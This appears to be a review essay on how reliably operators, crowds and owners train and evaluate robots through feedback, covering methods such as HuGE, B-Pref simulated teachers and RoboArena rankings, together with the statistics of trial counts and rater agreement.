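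RECAP more than doubled successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding a varied pile of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks. The company also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours, fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and assemble boxes for real packaging in a factory. These long runs are good evidence that feedback from skilled staff can train a useful robot, but they don't show how skilled the staff have to be.

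People also judged the trained robots' attempts on several measures of quality. If these judges missed the same faults as the people who gave the training verdicts, the published success rates don't reflect those faults.

### Letting a crowd choose where the robot explores

Takeovers need someone at the controls throughout training. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) introduces HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), a method that needs only occasional clicks from people who may be on another continent. HuGE uses their feedback only to decide where the robot should explore, never as a reward.

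An engineer first specifies a goal situation, for example with a picture of the finished job. People then see two situations the robot has already reached and click on the one that looks closer to the goal. A network learns from these clicks to estimate how far each situation is from the goal, using the standard model of comparisons. The robot picks a promising situation, returns to it with its current policy and moves at random from there, reaching new situations for people to compare.

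The policy learns from the robot's own movements. If a series of actions moved the gripper from the left of the table to the right, the program stores them as an example of how to get from left to right, whether or not anyone wanted the gripper there. Researchers call this hindsight relabelling. People's wrong clicks don't make these examples incorrect, but they may send the robot to a useless corner, and the policy then learns how to get there.

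The cost of wrong clicks follows from the rule for choosing where to go:

P(choose situation i) ∝ exp(−α f_i)

Here f_i is the estimated distance from situation i to the goal, and α sets how strongly the estimates influence the program's choice. Suppose three situations are at distances 1, 2 and 3. With α at 1, the robot returns to the nearest one, the best starting point, 67 per cent of the time. If bad clicks reverse the estimates, that share falls to 9 per cent, a factor of about seven. With α at 3, the same reversal cuts the share from 95 per cent to 0.2 per cent, a factor of about 400. The robot would eventually succeed in either case, but a physical robot may wear out first.

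HuGE is robust partly because people's clicks never have to define the goal, but this restricts it to jobs with a recognisable end state. It can learn to put a cup on a shelf, but clicks showing which picture is nearer to the finished job cannot teach it to avoid someone's laptop on the way. Hindsight relabelling can even preserve a dangerous route, because it treats whatever state the robot reached as the goal.

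Torne and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels using a simulated teacher in a four-room maze. Noisier distance judgements from the teacher slowed learning, but the robot still learned to reach the goal. Even when they stopped giving labels before the robot reached the last room, it eventually got there through random exploration. Another method, which turned comparisons into a reward, failed to complete the same maze.

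For the crowd experiment, the researchers recruited 109 unpaid volunteers in 13 countries through the collaborators' acquaintances. The volunteers needed no expertise. They compared pictures of a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet in that order. The researchers suggested that each volunteer make 30 comparisons, which took less than two minutes on average, and volunteers could click "I don't know". The robot learned the task from 2,678 labels, and did better than when it learned from labels that a program generated from a simple reward function.

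The robot trained by the crowd also did better than one trained by four people, which Torne and colleagues take as a sign that variety among raters does no harm. But the four people supplied only 1,670 labels, so the crowd's robot may simply have had more feedback. We also can't tell from the experiment how many of the crowd's clicks were wrong, because the tests with known error used simulated labels.

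On a physical robot, HuGE used one annotator instead of a crowd, and the robot began with five imperfect demonstrations. It learned to pick up and place an object from about 130 labels, in 20 hours of training according to the main text or around 30 according to the appendix. It learned to draw the letter U from 150 labels in about six hours. Torne and colleagues report five evaluation attempts for each task, too few for a precise success rate.

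At the crowd's pace of about four seconds per comparison, 130 labels would take a person only about nine minutes. Robot time is the main constraint. The researchers found that asking for labels more often reduces robot time but requires more labels, so they suggest asking more often on real hardware than in simulation.

### Teaching by the people who will use the robot

A household robot may have to learn from its owners rather than from an expert or a crowd. How well they can teach it depends on the task and the controls. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (*How Should We Teach Robots?*, 2026) had eight people teach an arm three tasks on an electronic test board, by guiding the arm by hand, with a joystick and with hand gestures. Five of them had never guided a robot by hand, and seven had never controlled one with gestures. The researchers then replayed nearly all of the 168 demonstrations at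 least three times each, with the objects in the same positions. The table shows how often the replays completed the task.

| Task | Guiding by hand | Joystick | Hand gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a peg in a bowl | 88.0% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| Touch a point with a probe, then put it in a bowl | 83.0% | 80.3% | 72.2% |
| Wrap a cable around a fixture | 58.1% | 53.1% | 48.8% |

The task affected the results more than the controls did. Every way of teaching worked well for the peg, and none worked well for the cable. Most failures came from the movement itself, such as a slipping grasp, a badly aimed probe or an unfinished wrap. Few happened because the person giving the example misunderstood the task.

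The successful demonstrators moved smoothly, made few unnecessary corrections and seemed to plan the whole task before they began. Demonstrations by people who hesitated or kept turning the gripper were less likely to work. When people repeated a demonstration, the later attempt was usually more direct and more reliable. A robot could therefore ask for a second demonstration and discard the first, unless the extra movement in the first had a purpose, such as avoiding a fragile object.

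A robot can directly test the quality of a demonstration by replaying it before adding it to its training data. Ratings have no equivalent test. However, Vanc and colleagues judged about 4 per cent of the demonstrations unsafe to replay repeatedly because they could damage the arm or the board, and in a kitchen a failed replay may break something. A successful replay also shows only that the movement works when the objects are in the same place. The study did not test whether a policy trained on the demonstrations would work with a new arrangement.

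*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study closer to everyday use. Participants will be people who care for older adults, including doctors, nurses, therapists, relatives and neighbours, and will have no background in robotics or computer science. They will teach a pair of robot arms in the Aware Home, a Georgia Tech research house, without live advice from a robotics expert.

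One group makes three visits. On the first, participants practise breaking a job into skills and watch videos of how an expert would do it. On the second, they teach the robot arms assigned household tasks. A language-based program comments on their plan, and they can watch the robot try what it has learned, either physically or in augmented reality. On the third, they choose their own tasks. The other group skips the first visit.

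The published plan contains no results, but Moorman and colleagues will address a gap in the other studies by comparing how well participants think the robot will perform with how well it does. Owners decide when to stop teaching, and one who overestimates the robot will stop too soon. A weakness of the comparison between groups is that participants who get the introductory training also get an extra visit to practice with the robot, and people tend to improve at guiding robots over several sessions. The researchers intend to adjust for the number of visits, but in this design the extra visit and the training always go together.

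Some robots learn from people who have not agreed to teach them. Del Duchetto's *Learning from human feedback* describes a museum robot that tries to make its guided tours more engaging by learning from its visitors. A visitor who wanders off may be bored or looking for the café, and the robot cannot ask for a second demonstration.

### Operators, crowds and owners compared

No study described here had experts, crowds and owners train the same robot on the same task. RECAP's robots did the hardest work, but they also had the largest amount of general training, so their success does not show how much better experts are than other people at training robots. The closest evidence on untrained users comes from Chisari and colleagues, whose participants practised for five minutes and then trained simulated arms to average success rates of 90 to 94 per cent. However, the tasks were short, and the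 method let people reject behaviour they could not correct. Judging by Vanc and colleagues' figures for cable wrapping, the same people would probably struggle to supply good examples of a longer job that needs constant contact.

Crowds, by contrast, can answer easy questions about a picture at any hour, and HuGE doesn't need the answers immediately, but crowd workers can't intervene in time when a robot starts to drop a jar. They can also judge only what the picture shows. An owner may operate a robot less skilfully than Physical Intelligence's staff and answer more slowly than a crowd, but still be the only person who knows which cupboard the cups belong in. A robot could learn how to handle a cup from expert corrections and where to put it from the owner's feedback, which would require less skill from the owner than teaching the whole job.

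## How claims of reliability are tested

Researchers who call operators, crowds or owners reliable may have tested anything from whether one person gives the same verdict twice to whether the trained robot does its job. The table lists five tests, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rater the same clips again | The rater keeps to one standard | Mistakes the rater repeats |
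| Compare raters with one another | The feedback depends little on who gives it | Mistakes that everyone makes |
| Compare the feedback with an outcome measured independently | The feedback follows a stated goal | Anything the measurement leaves out |
| Predict the feedback of people who are not in the training data | The model works for new raters | Mistakes that new and old raters share |
| Train a policy and run it on a physical robot | The feedback was good enough for that robot, task and learning program | Rare failures, faults the judges can't see, and success that had other causes |

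A trained robot's success rate is the strongest test, but it doesn't replace the others. If the robot fails, its success rate won't show whether the raters, the reward model or the gripper caused the failure. Repeated clips and a measured outcome can narrow down the cause. A robot can also succeed despite poor feedback, because it already had general training or found the goal by chance. One way to check is to train a second copy on the same labels, shuffled among the clips. If both copies do equally well, the success is no evidence that the raters were reliable.

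The third test requires an outcome that raters haven't seen. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated behaviour. The simulator's total reward was displayed above each clip as a guide for close cases, so volunteers whose answers matched the simulator may have just read the number. But in some pairs, most volunteers chose the clip with the lower total because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. These answers are errors if the goal is to maximise the simulator's reward, but they correct the reward if the goal is behaviour that people like. Researchers have to decide which goal applies before they count mistakes.

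In *CHARM*, Fang and colleagues did not meet the fourth test, because they predicted the ratings of people who had also supplied training data. They could have met it by leaving each participant out of the training data in turn and predicting that person's ratings, which would also have shown whether the model failed badly for a few people. Even then, good predictions might not carry over to a factory, because all the participants were passers-by in one university building.

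### Simulated teachers

Because people take time to answer, most researchers develop their methods with simulated teachers. *B-Pref*, which Lee and colleagues published in 2021, made these teachers less perfect. Its program looks up the true reward of two clips and then follows four steps:

1. If both clips earn less than a set minimum, it skips the question.
2. If their totals are nearly equal, it declares a tie.
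3. Otherwise, it chooses a clip using the standard model of comparisons, with a rationality coefficient set by the researcher. It can also give more weight to the end of each clip.
4. It reverses the choice with a fixed probability.

Different settings produce six simulated teachers. "Oracle" always picks the clip with more reward. "Stoc" chooses probabilistically, with a rationality coefficient of 1, and "Mistake" reverses 10 per cent of its answers. "Skip" leaves some questions unanswered, and "Equal" rates some pairs of clips as ties. "Myopic" gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so a stumble 20 steps before the end counts 12 per cent as much as one in the last step.

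Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time to isolate its effect, although a real person may be forgetful, careless and short-sighted all at once. For a simulated four-legged robot, which was hard to train, learners did better with "Skip" or "Equal" than with "Oracle". Forcing a choice between two nearly equal attempts can therefore impair learning, even when the choice is technically correct.

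Researchers still test their methods by adding errors to simulated feedback. *TREND* (2025) tested its method with 20, 30 and 40 per cent of a simulated teacher's labels reversed at random. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* simulated users with different preferences, then added mistakes that changed 16 or 28 per cent of their labels. These tests show how a method copes with the errors researchers add. They don't show what happens when a person misses a contact hidden from the camera or becomes stricter as the robot improves, because the simulated teacher's labels come directly from the simulator's reward. Researchers usually grade the trained policy with the same reward, so the labels are correct by definition, apart from the added errors.

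### A crowd against a simulated teacher

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the "Oracle" teacher with people. They trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. For each task, they trained one version on the simulator's own reward, one on a simulated teacher's comparisons and one on a crowd's comparisons, and repeated the training ten times.

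The crowd was made up of 2,033 people in 46 countries. Fifty of them judged each pair of clips and could prefer either clip, call a tie or answer "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label, and the researchers dropped a pair if most people answered "cannot tell". The walker received labels for 100 pairs in each of ten rounds. The last round came after 190,000 of its 500,000 training steps.

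The table shows each walker's score as a share of what the version trained on the simulator's reward earned at the same stage.

| Training steps | Source of labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 190,000 | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to 190,000 | Simulated teacher | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Simulated teacher | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

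Labels from people and from the simulated teacher gave nearly the same results until the last round. After that, the walkers trained on the simulated teacher's labels performed better, slightly in running and by a wide margin in standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people guide a robot less well once its attempts all come close to the target behaviour. They consider simulated teachers suitable for developing methods, but warn that conclusions about final performance drawn from them may not hold for people.

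The scoring may also have put the crowd at a disadvantage. The simulator's reward was used both to produce the simulated teacher's labels and to score every walker. If the crowd had a slightly different idea of good standing, its walkers would score lower even if they did what the crowd wanted. In one example, a walker trained on the crowd's labels for walking was running, with both feet off the ground at the same time. The crowd may have missed this or may not have minded.

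The first round is a cleaner comparison because no walker had received feedback yet, so everyone labeled the same 200 pairs. The researchers trained new walkers on these labels for 20,000 steps.

| Task | Crowd and simulated teacher gave the same label | Score with crowd labels | Score with simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

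The crowd's labels worked better on all three tasks. On the running task, the two sources agreed on only 58 per cent of the pairs, but their labels produced almost equally good walkers. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that labels do not need to agree strongly to produce similar performance.

That conclusion is sound within its limits, but the running result supports it less than it seems to. The simulated teacher never called a tie in this round, so every tie in the crowd's labels counted as a disagreement, and many of the mismatches were ties rather than opposite choices. Running is also the hardest task. After so little training, even the walker that learned from the simulator's reward may hardly have begun to run, in which case the labels could have made little difference. In walking, the labels agreed most often, but the scores differed most. Agreement with a simulated teacher was thus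 a poor guide to performance in both tasks.

Metcalf and colleagues think the crowd's ties helped. Early in training, both clips mostly show a body thrashing about. A tie trains the reward model to rate the two as about equally bad, while the simulated teacher always picks one as better.

People also agreed least when their feedback was most useful. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for many raters, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, when the crowd's walkers were about to fall behind. The researchers then tested whether it helps to train only on pairs people agree on. Walkers trained on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement in the first round scored 0.55 in standing and 0.56 in walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for those trained on a random selection. In running, the high-agreement pairs scored 1.08 and the random ones 1.01, a difference within the normal variation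 between training runs. The pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results on every task. High-agreement pairs probably have obvious answers, so a reward model trained only on them learns little about close cases. Discarding every disputed pair may therefore make the robot worse.

Each crowd label also summarised 50 answers. If each person is right 65 per cent of the time and errs independently, the majority of 50 is right about 99 per cent of the time. The study therefore doesn't show how well a robot would learn from one person's answers.

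### Other comparisons with simulated teachers

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) paid about 100 workers with no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning to give feedback. They gave the workers instructions and five labelled examples with explanations. They also mixed in clips they had labelled themselves and discarded feedback that fell below an accuracy threshold on those clips. In a test with clips of a car turning left, the examples and the filter each increased the workers' agreement with the researchers, which finally reached 98 per cent. Some of the increase follows directly from the filter, because it removes feedback that disagrees with the researchers too often. Any mistakes in the researchers' own labels would also be counted as correct.

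Yuan and colleagues then trained policies on the crowd's labels and on a simulated teacher's. For simulated robots that walk, hop and run, which labels worked better depended on the reward model. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100, one learning program averaged 52 with the crowd's labels and 75 with the simulated ones when the reward model was a simple network. With a transformer, a network that can weigh events across the whole clip, the same crowd labels averaged 72 and the simulated ones 63. A finding that human labels are "as good as" simulated ones therefore applies only to the learner used to test it.

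In three driving tasks, policies trained on the crowd's labels succeeded in 71 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 63 per cent for those trained on simulated labels and 70 per cent for those trained on a carefully designed, hand-written reward with eight parts. These averages come from three training runs, so the difference between 71 and 70 per cent is too small to be meaningful, but policies trained on the crowd's labels evidently did no worse than those trained on the hand-written reward.

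*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a newer comparison, found that its method averaged 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human labels across seven sets of recordings. This small gap came entirely from a simulated walker, whose score fell from 108 to 91 in one set and from 66 to 59 in another.

The word "human" can be misleading in such comparisons. Four people without a robotics background labelled the manipulation tasks, but the walking and hopping labels came from a public collection that other studies also use. Rajaram and colleagues explain that experts labelled that collection using fixed criteria, and that each dataset contains only 100 or 500 pairs. Good results with these labels show that a method can learn from a few careful experts. All the policies in these comparisons ran in simulation.

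### How many trials separate two policies

Tests on a physical robot are slow, so many studies run too few of them. Suppose one policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent. The number of trials each policy needs is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference between equal policies to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call its power. Here, n is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or 196, so the study needs about 200 trials per policy. To tell 80 from 85 per cent, it would need about 900. For 60 against 70 per cent, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a figure of 356.

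With 20 trials each, the 80 per cent policy would match or beat the 90 per cent policy about a quarter of the time. *Physical AI* also notes that a robot with 20 successes in 20 trials could have a true success rate as low as 83 per cent. According to *RoboLab* (2026), which tests policies in simulation, ten trials leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the true rate is near 50 per cent.

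In Teegavarapu and colleagues' coffee-bean experiment, the success rate was 70 per cent with the bonus for corrections and 30 per cent without it, based on ten attempts each. If the bonus had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur about 18 per cent of the time. The bonus may well have helped, but 20 attempts are too few to establish that.

Researchers can save trials by starting both policies from the same object positions and looking only at the starts where one succeeds and the other fails. They can also use a sequential test, which checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once it is strong enough, with stricter thresholds to allow for the repeated checking. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to graded scores, which separate a robot that nearly folded a shirt from one that never touched it. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a difference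 that took 80 trials to establish from successes and failures but 18 from graded scores.

However, the standards of the observers who give those grades can drift, just as raters' can. A checklist of visible steps reduces this risk, as does running the two policies in random order so that drift affects both equally.

### How many people stand behind the ratings

The 4,655 ratings in *CHARM* came from only 46 people. Ratings from one person resemble each other because the same person is strict or generous, attentive or careless throughout. For an average over people, such as mean accuracy, the number of independent ratings that would carry the same information is roughly

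N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of ratings, m is the number per person, and ρ is the within-person correlation, which measures how much more alike two ratings are when they come from the same person. With 101 ratings per person and a ρ of 0.1, the denominator, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is 11, so the 4,655 ratings carry about as much information as 420 independent ones.

Collecting more ratings from the same people would barely help. If each of the 46 people gave twice as many ratings, the equivalent number of independent ratings would rise only to about 440, and it could never exceed 460 however many they gave. Recruiting twice as many people would raise it to about 840.

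The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the right value depends on the measurement. For accuracy, ρ can be estimated from the published results. If everyone had been equally accurate, chance alone would have given the individual scores a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 10.9 points, which implies that ρ was about 0.04 and that the ratings were equivalent to roughly 970 independent ones. The penalty also shrinks when everyone rates the same two clips and the researcher compares the clips, because a strict person marks both down.

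One robot trial can affect the results of later ones. In the simulated factory of *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), each job starts from whatever state earlier jobs left behind, so one dropped part can spoil the next five jobs. The paper recommends either treating the whole run as one observation or allowing for the dependence between jobs, which is hard to estimate from a few runs.

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tests the robot in a way similar to the repeated-clip test for raters. It runs one trained policy twice from the same object positions and counts how many outcomes change. If the policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time and every trial is independent, about 32 per cent of outcomes should change. If far fewer change, the starting position largely decides the outcome, and testing new positions is more informative than repeating old ones.

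### Blind comparisons of finished policies

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) used human judgement to rank robot policies rather than to train them. Evaluators at seven universities used the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, an evaluator set up a scene and task of their choice, and a server assigned two of seven policies without naming them. The evaluator ran both from closely matched starting conditions, gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained the choice. The evaluators made 612 comparisons in total.

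Atreya and colleagues extended the standard model of comparisons to turn evaluators' choices into a ranking of policies. The standard model treats every comparison as equally informative, but two policies can look the same on a very easy or very hard task even if one is much better. The extended model also estimates how hard the tasks are and whether a policy is unusually good at some of them, using only the evaluators' choices.

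To check the ranking from blind comparisons, the researchers built a reference ranking. After each comparison, they had the evaluator run and score the other five policies on the same task, which made 4,284 attempts in total, and they ranked the policies by average progress score. The ranking from blind comparisons matched this reference better than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

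This check is weaker than a comparison with an independently measured outcome. The same evaluators gave the preferences and the progress scores, on the same tasks and partly for the same attempts. If they all overrated policies that moved confidently, both rankings would share that error. The conventional evaluation used other tasks, so it would match the reference less closely even if it were just as accurate for those tasks. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* also criticises *RoboArena* for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

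The result does show that many imperfect judgements can produce a stable ranking. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so 612 comparisons give about 29 per pair. If an evaluator prefers the better policy 65 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a majority of 29 will be right about 95 per cent of the time. Training a reward model is harder because it must score vast numbers of behaviours, most of which nobody has labelled. A reliable ranking of seven policies therefore doesn't show that each label behind it is reliable enough to train a robot.

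Evaluators regularly gave two attempts the same progress score but still clearly preferred one, for instance because it was quicker or more confident. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both progress scores and preferences. They did not test what happens if some evaluators answer at random or try to mislead, and they warn that a ranking may lose its value once developers start optimising for it.

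### What RoboColosseum adds

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran blind comparisons on a larger scale, with 5,699 at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. Full-time operators tested five robot policies and three general-purpose AI models on four types of robot.

The most useful addition is a test of whether different sites rank the models in the same order. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites at random into two groups and ranked the models separately in each. On two types of robot, about 85 per cent of the pairs of models had the same order in both groups. On the third, a cheap arm called the SO-101, only 59 per cent did, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The sites may have differed, or the models may have performed too similarly on that arm for their order to mean much.

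The researchers also measured how many comparisons it takes to get a stable ranking. Random subsets of about 1,100 comparisons put 90 per cent of the pairs in the same order as the full data, and it took about 4,750 to reach 95 per cent. But a subset of 4,750 contains most of the full 5,699, so the two rankings would be similar even if both were wrong. Choosing the most uncertain pairs for the next comparison reduced the number needed for 90 per cent from about 1,000 to between 400 and 500.

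The main ranking in *RoboColosseum* doesn't use the evaluators' preferences. It estimates each model's ability from whether it completed its tasks, with the formula

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

People judge whether each model succeeded and rate the task's difficulty from 1 to 10, and the program can revise the difficulty rating based on the results. If both models fail, the result indicates that the task was hard but gives almost no information about which model is better. This happened often, since no model completed more than 13 per cent of the tasks in any category. The 85 per cent agreement between sites is therefore evidence that rankings by task success can be reproducible, but not that people at different sites share the same preferences.

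The ranking also changed when Nguyen and colleagues trained the five robot policies on new tasks, using 100 demonstrations of each task. The policies that had done best before this training were often not the best afterwards, and on the Franka arm the last-ranked policy moved to first. Five policies are too few for a precise estimate, but an owner who plans to teach a robot at home can't assume that the leader on a public ranking will learn best.

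### What a human ranking can certify

*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses *RoboArena*'s human scores to test three reward models that judge robots from video and a written instruction. The first was trained on recordings of successful robots and altered versions of those recordings. The second used GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025, to assess the video frames. The third was a vision-language model further trained on task progress.

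Tian and colleagues checked whether three reward models ranked pairs of robot attempts in the same order as human scores did, using only pairs whose human scores differed. The models matched the human order in 72 to 77 per cent of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but in only 52 to 62 per cent for tool use, where guessing would match 50 per cent. The models often rewarded apparent progress despite obvious faults. For example, all three gave high rewards to a video in which a robot lifted a lid but knocked it into a bowl the robot had been told to avoid.

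The researchers attribute this to a shortage of recorded failures. Written descriptions of failures hardly helped the model based on GPT-5. Adding video examples improved its accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment rewards for the failures improved it by about 10 per cent on pouring and tool use. The researchers chose those rewards to fit the human preferences in *RoboArena*, so the gain is evidence only when measured on attempts that weren't used to choose them.

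Tian and colleagues treat the human order as the truth. But the scores for each task came from one evaluator, so the data don't show how often a second person would have given the same order. Suppose evaluators order a pair correctly with probability q, and a reward model does so with probability a. If their errors are independent, the model will match the evaluator with probability

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

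A reward model that is right 80 per cent of the time would match 77 per cent of human rankings if evaluators are right 95 per cent of the time, as they might be for picking up a cup. It would match 68 per cent if evaluators are right only 80 per cent of the time on tool use. Evaluators' errors could then account for more than half of the drop from 77 to 62 per cent. A second rating of some attempts would show whether this is happening.

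Reward models may fail mainly because they can't sense force or touch. Tian and colleagues reject this explanation because people judge the same behaviour well without such sensors, but that doesn't rule it out. *RoboArena*'s evaluators ran the robots themselves and could walk around the table, but in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people who had only video misjudged whether a tool was touching a patient.

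If people disagree because they want different things, a reward model has no single ranking to match. Suppose three evaluators rank policies A, B and C from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The standard model of comparisons would give all three policies the same score, and more votes from the same evaluators would only make that tie look more certain, even though each evaluator has a clear favourite.

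A human ranking can therefore show only that a particular group tended to prefer one policy to another on the tasks they tried, not that the preferred policy is safe or that it suits an owner who was in the minority. When the robot is meant to serve that owner, the relevant test is how well the ranking or reward model predicts the owner's choices.

### What a study has to report

Readers first need to know who the raters were, how many were excluded, and why. Exclusions like those made by Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues can make the group of raters more uniform. Researchers should also report what raters were told, what they could see, including the camera angle and any on-screen score, and whether they could skip a clip or call a tie.

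Agreement figures are useful only if researchers also report how many clips were repeated, how many ratings each person gave and how the ratings were distributed. Readers need the distribution to correct for chance agreement. If researchers compare feedback with an outcome, they should say who or what measured the outcome. If they claim that a model works for new people, they should say how they divided the raters between training and testing.

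A study of a trained robot should give the number of training runs as well as the number of trials, because ten trials of one lucky policy don't show that the same feedback would work again. It should describe the starting positions and the rule for stopping, and say whether the judges knew which policy they were watching. It also has to count attempts that someone stopped for safety. Nguyen and colleagues score these as failures. When they stopped one policy after its first attempt at a drawer task, they counted its remaining 24 trials as failures too. The study should also report a confidence interval for the success rate. For example, 18 successes in 20 trials is a rate of 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 97 per cent.

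The individual labels are worth publishing alongside the majority verdicts because they let other researchers check whether errors cluster on certain clips, whether a minority consistently wanted something else, and whether the robot would have learned the same behaviour from one person's feedback.
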